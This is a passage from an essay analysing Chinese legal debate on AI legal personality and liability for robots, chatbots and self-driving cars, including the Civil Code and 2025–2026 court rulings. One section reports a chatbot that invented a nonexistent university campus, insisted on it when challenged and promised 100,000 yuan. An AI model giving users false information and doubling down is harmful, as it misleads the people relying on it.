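Yuan also expected humans and AI to remain different. According to Yang and Fanaei, he thought that even AI with a will of its own would have only limited rights and duties, because it is structured and produced differently from a human. Yuan therefore saw a robot's personality as limited, whereas Yang thinks the same difference rules personality out.

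| | Person or thing? | Who pays? | What does the label add? | Could future AI change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Lixin | Thing, in the highest class | Designers, producers and sellers, with claims against hackers; careless owners | It separates robots from ordinary things but does not change who pays | No, apart from one unclear passage |
| Wu Handong | Not a person while humans control it | People or companies | He proposes no new label | Possibly, if nobody controls the robot |
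| Yuan Zeng | Person with limited personality | The robot, through compulsory insurance that people fund | The victim can claim against the robot | No, its personality stays limited |
| Guo Shaofei | Electronic person | The robot directly, and the people behind it indirectly and up to a limit | The robot can act as an agent, and the people behind it owe less | AI can already qualify; Guo leaves out superintelligence |

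The unclear passage ends Yang and Fanaei's discussion of product liability. They write that some scholars see no problem in using product liability for now, because present robots cannot bear liability themselves. They then write that a robot will have to bear its own liability in future, and that once it has legal personality it can enjoy rights as a legal subject, though it would bear liability differently from a human. They end by citing *Reconstruction of Order*, a book on AI and society, as Jin (2017).

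They are probably reporting Jin's view, since the passage begins with "some scholars" and they had earlier cited the same book for the case in favour of personality. But they don't reply to that view, and no "according to Jin" separates the sentences about the future from their own opinion. Elsewhere they write, citing an Iranian author, that AI has not yet reached the stage at which natural personality would be justified. That "yet" is also hard to reconcile with a line that robots can never cross.

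Much of the biological argument is compatible with robots one day becoming legal persons, as companies are, even if they can never be natural persons. But this distinction does not reconcile the two positions, because Yang and Fanaei also write that no robot, at any level, can hold civil rights, perform civil duties or take on civil liability. If they did endorse Jin's prediction, they would have to give up that broader claim, and Yang would be much closer to Sun Zhanli, who thought robots might gain a legal status of their own in the age of strong AI.

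## Objections, the Civil Code and the return of the question, 2019 to 2026

Yang made his biological argument before his work with Fanaei. Shi Guanbin, who surveyed the debate in 2019, found it in Yang's 2018 article on robots and listed Yang, with Wu Handong and Zheng Ge, among the opponents of legal personality.

Shi also reports that supporters call the limited personality they want for AI 准人格. English translators would probably use "quasi-personality" for this as well as for Yang's term, 类人格, but Yang applies his term to things. The difference matters for an objection that Feng Jie published the same year.

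### Feng's two conditions

Feng sets two conditions for being a person in law. The first, a factual one, is having a will, which means being aware of rights and duties, choosing whether to use the rights, and adjusting one's behaviour to the duties. The second, a normative one, is that the law has good reason to give someone or something rights and duties at all. Feng thinks both are necessary. Slaves, for example, had a will like anybody else's, but lawmakers still denied them personality.

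Feng's idea of a will is demanding. Chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors and grieve for dead relatives, and if a keeper hits one for snatching another's banana, it stops snatching. In Feng's view, it has learned that snatching leads to a blow but does not know that snatching is wrong. Humans also understand the meaning that law gives to an act, such as whether a signature marries two people, transfers a house or vouches for a statement.

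Feng argues that robots fail for the same reason. A robot that works out its own rules from data has found only regularities, in which one action leads to permission and another to punishment. Companies meet the factual condition through their human officers, but nobody acts for a robot in this way, so if its behaviour is attributed to anyone, it must be to a human.

Feng thinks robots also fail the normative condition. It would be pointless to make a robot apologise or go to prison, because it cannot think "I was wrong". Feng adds that people can pay for the damage without the law treating the robot as a person. Feng allows one exception, for a robot that can itself profit from what it does. But a robot can only keep a profit if the law already lets it own property, so the exception assumes the personality it is supposed to justify.

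The factual condition is too strict even for humans, because a newborn does not understand norms. Shi makes this point against other opponents of personality, who require qualities of mind and spirit that the law does not demand of people without legal capacity. Feng could reply that a guardian acts for the baby, and does compare company officers to the representative of a person who lacks capacity. But if a human representative can supply the missing will for a baby or a company, lawmakers could appoint one for a robot too. Feng's argument then depends mostly on the normative condition.

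Feng also argues that an entity either has legal personality or does not. A company has fewer rights than a human being, but it is still fully a legal person. Whether something is a person must be decided first, separately from how many rights it has. Feng therefore rejects two in-between statuses from the English-language literature, Peter Asaro's "quasi-personality" (准人格) and a borderline status that Feng attributes to Lawrence Solum. Feng does not cite Yang.

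Yang can accept all of this, because he classes robots as things, but the objection is stronger against his use of the word "personality". Feng points out that the law can protect something without bringing it any closer to being a person. Chinese criminal law punishes people who destroy property, and the German constitution protects animals, but neither gives rights to what it protects. Yang's class of ethical things also offers protection without rights, so it gives him no reason to speak of personality.

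### A person that somebody owns

Shi rejects Feng's view that robots cannot be persons. Some opponents, following Kant, had argued that giving machines personality would degrade human beings. Shi answers that companies have long been legal persons and are still tools humans use to make money, and that a robot with legal personality would be a tool too.

Shi applies this literally in his own design. The robot would be a new kind of civil subject, but its owner would keep full ownership of it and could dispose of its earnings. After its compulsory insurance had paid out once, the owner could insure it again. If no insurer would accept the robot, it could no longer take part in transactions, and an owner who let it continue uninsured would be jointly liable for all the consequences.

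Shi's robot is a person that somebody owns, which is almost the reverse of Yang's view of the robot as a thing with part of a person's name. The closest parallel to Shi's robot is a company with a single shareholder, but that shareholder owns only the shares and cannot simply spend the company's money. Feng would probably say that Shi has made the robot both a person and a thing.

The scheme also depends on insurers. Zhang Wei (章伟, 2026), in *AI相关风险，能落入传统保险的保障范围吗？*, a study of whether traditional insurance covers AI risks, found that China still had no mature insurance designed for AI liability. Some large international insurers had begun to exclude losses from a company's use of AI, but Zhang Wei knew of no public case in which a Chinese insurer had refused a claim for that reason. Under Shi's rules, a robot refused insurance would go out of service, so insurers would strongly influence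 which robots could act as persons.

Shi saw no urgency because existing law offered other answers. Copyright law could treat a robot's writing as the work of the human using it, and product liability or special insurance could cover self-driving cars. Shi also thought it foolish for humans to write laws for a superintelligence with a mind of its own. Some colleagues were more impatient with the subject, and Shi mentions a 2019 critique that called current research on AI and law "anti-intellectual".

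In 2020 Zhang Anyi (张安毅), of Henan University of Economics and Law, also argued for product liability. *Artificial Intelligence Infringement* treats AI as a product with special functions until it becomes a civil subject. Zhang wanted to make designers liable too, reverse the burden of proof for design defects and write ethical requirements into product standards. Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng made the first two proposals in the same year, and Yang also made the first.

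Zhang Anyi nevertheless calls product liability an expedient, and wants future legislation to prepare for AI that can manage itself and take responsibility as an independent subject. Yang says no robot can ever do this. The two would decide any case a court could hear today the same way, so their disagreement does not affect victims for now.

### What the Civil Code recognises

China adopted its Civil Code in May 2020. Article 2 names three kinds of civil subject: natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations, such as partnerships. AI is not among them. The drafters followed Wang Liming's advice and did not adopt Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei's idea of declaring all civil subjects equal "other than AI".

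The Code does contain one status that seems to fall between person and non-person. Under article 16, a fetus counts as having legal capacity for purposes such as inheriting property and receiving gifts, but if it is stillborn, it is treated as never having had that capacity. Feng could describe the fetus as a person with very few rights. Even so, the article shows that Chinese lawmakers can grant personality for a limited purpose when they see a reason to. They did so here to protect a future human being, a reason that does not apply to robots.

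### A guardian for AI

Generative AI gave supporters of personality new arguments. In *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* ("Rethinking the Establishment of AI's Legal Subject Status", 2024), Sun Na (孙那), of Xi'an Jiaotong University, argues that generative AI systems should have a legal status of their own. Sun cites their ability to think and understand, their interaction with the real world, and their number of parameters (adjustable internal values), which Sun says is approaching the scale of the human brain.

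The number of parameters is a poor argument for giving AI legal personality, because the law has never based personality on brain size. The argument about understanding is stronger. Feng's comparison with the chimpanzee is harder to accept than it was in 2019, now that a chatbot can explain the difference between breaking a rule and risking a punishment. Feng could still reply that a system can give the right explanation without understanding the norm.

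Sun Na would use a legal fiction to treat AI as a person with limited capacity, the category that Chinese law applies to older children and to adults who cannot fully understand what they are doing. A guardian, either a human or a company, would be responsible for the AI and act for it. This fills the gap that Feng had identified between robots and companies.

It could also work well for victims. Under article 1188 of the Civil Code, compensation comes first from the ward's own property, and the guardian pays any shortfall. If lawmakers extended this rule to the care robot that drops a patient and made the nursing home its guardian, the robot's insurance and earnings would cover 240,000 yuan of the 300,000, and the home would owe the other 60,000. A court could reduce that amount if the home had supervised the robot properly.

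But the law could also make the home liable as the robot's keeper, just as it makes people liable for their dogs. Guardianship exists mainly for the ward's benefit, and it is hard to see what a robot would gain from it. When one model holds millions of conversations at once, it is also unclear whether the ward would be the model, the app or each conversation. Each choice would make different property available to compensate a victim.

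*人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* (2024) also defends personality by legal fiction, and starts from human interests instead of the machine's abilities. It argues that all legal subjects are constructions modelled on the human being and meant to serve human purposes, and that AI can fit this pattern. It calls for rules on how an AI subject begins and ends, who supervises it, what property it has and how it bears liability.

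This is a better foundation than comparing models with brains, because it does not depend on whether AI really understands anything. It also makes the case for personality entirely practical, since supporters have to show that a supervised legal person would serve people better than liability for the supervisor alone. This is close to the objection Zheng Ge raised in the first years of the debate.

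### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court soon had to consider whether an AI could make a promise. On 29 June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and said it would pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After the user showed it the university's website, it said it had made a mistake and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued the company that ran the chatbot there, claiming 9,999 yuan.

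The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026.

In ruling on the chatbot's promise, the court held that AI is not a civil subject and cannot declare an intention to be bound, according to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026). For the same reason, AI cannot be the company's agent, representative or messenger. The court added that the company had not used the chatbot to express its own intention or shown that it would stand by the chatbot's output, and that ordinary social expectations gave the user no good reason to rely on the promise.

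Cheng Xiao (程啸), a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented in the newspaper that the dispute about the promise was really about whether AI is an independent civil subject. He noted that AI is not biologically human and that current law has not made it a subject. His view is close to Yang's, but a change in the law could remove Cheng's second reason, while Yang's reasoning would still apply.

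The court's other reasons would still allow companies to be bound by contracts they make through AI. If a shop sets up a system to quote prices and tells customers it will honour them, the shop would probably be bound because it has expressed its own intention through a tool. The system would not have to be treated as the shop's agent. The same reasoning could cover Guo's care robot, which orders supplies for a patient. The patient might have to pay if they had authorised the robot to order the supplies, but might have a defence otherwise.

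The ruling gives less support to Yang's position on compensation. The court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it was at fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific purpose against which to test its quality, that its output is not usually highly dangerous, that the company cannot sufficiently foresee or control that output, and that liability without fault might hold back the industry.

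The third reason conflicts directly with Yang and Fanaei, who treat a machine's unpredictability as a reason to make its designer pay, while the Hangzhou court saw it as a reason to be more lenient. Xiao Wan (肖芄), a presiding judge at the court, added that no output of generative AI is fully reproducible. But a care robot that keeps learning may never lift two patients in quite the same way either. If that were enough to rule out product liability, many of the robots Yang had in mind would also be exempt.

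Fault liability still gives users some protection. The court required the company to screen strictly for illegal content, warn users prominently that answers might be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to make answers more reliable. The company had put up warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The user also failed to prove any actual loss, so the claim might well have failed under product liability too. The People's Court Daily reported in September 2026 that a court had held the provider liable in a different case, over a chatbot that invented a criminal accusation.

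### The Supreme People's Court divides AI in two

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court gave judges nationwide guidance on disputes involving AI in the 24-clause *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026). Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, writes that the document creates no new law but carries considerable authority in practice. Zhao also notes that the document does not treat AI as a responsible legal actor. Liability falls on the people and companies that develop, provide or use AI.

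In clause 3, the Supreme People's Court made fault-based liability the general rule for harm involving AI, unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what its developers did to prevent harm, and how far its users could foresee and control the result. Greater autonomy could therefore count against a developer who released an unpredictable system, or in favour of a user who could not have expected what happened, but it does not move responsibility to the machine.

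Product liability is one of the exceptions. Sun Haoliang (孙昊亮), vice president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explained in Legal Daily that it applies to physical AI products such as self-driving cars, because they act directly on people and property. Courts deciding whether such a product is defective should consider its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. In his view, generative AI falls outside this group because it mainly produces information and does not directly injure anyone.

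This supports Yang's position on robots. The patient whom the care robot drops can rely on product liability, and the court must consider the robot's learning. Yang and Fanaei would go further and automatically treat a breach of the designer's rules as a design defect. The guidance makes learning only one of several factors, so the patient could still lose.

The two groups will be harder to tell apart when a robot talks. The care robot counts as a product if it drops a patient. But if it uses a language model to tell the patient to take twice the correct dose, the physical injury comes from information. A court could call the whole robot a defective product, or treat the advice as a service and ask who was at fault. The European Union avoids part of this problem because its 2024 directive counts software as a product.

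In a guiding case of February 2026, China's top court held that drivers who use assistance systems remain liable even if they leave the driver's seat, as Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reported. Yang had divided accidents involving self-driving cars by whether the system was on or off. Under this ruling, that division would give the wrong answer for cars with assistance systems, which are less automated.

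The September guidance lets courts divide liability for assisted driving between the driver, the producer and the seller. Shen Weixing (申卫星), who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua, calls this 人机共担, meaning that human and machine share the burden. Each bears a share based on its degree of responsibility, or an equal share if that degree can't be determined. Like Yang's "liability of the car", the phrase makes the machine sound responsible, although companies and people pay.

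The top court was equally firm about the role of humans in intellectual property cases. Li Jian (李剑), one of its senior judges, said that nobody escapes liability for copyright infringement merely because AI generated the work. According to a People's Court Daily summary of the guidance, a person who uses AI to make an invention counts as its inventor if that person made the creative contribution. The judges could not agree on whether AI-generated works can have copyright and left the question open.

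China still has no general AI statute. Scholars have proposed their own texts, including the *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), which a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences project drafted and DigiChina translated. In July 2026 the national planning agency said it would speed up work on an AI law, as the law firm Merits & Tree noted in its monthly bulletin. Interim measures on human-like interactive AI took effect the same month. Their title uses the word "services" for these systems, the category the Hangzhou court used for the chatbot.
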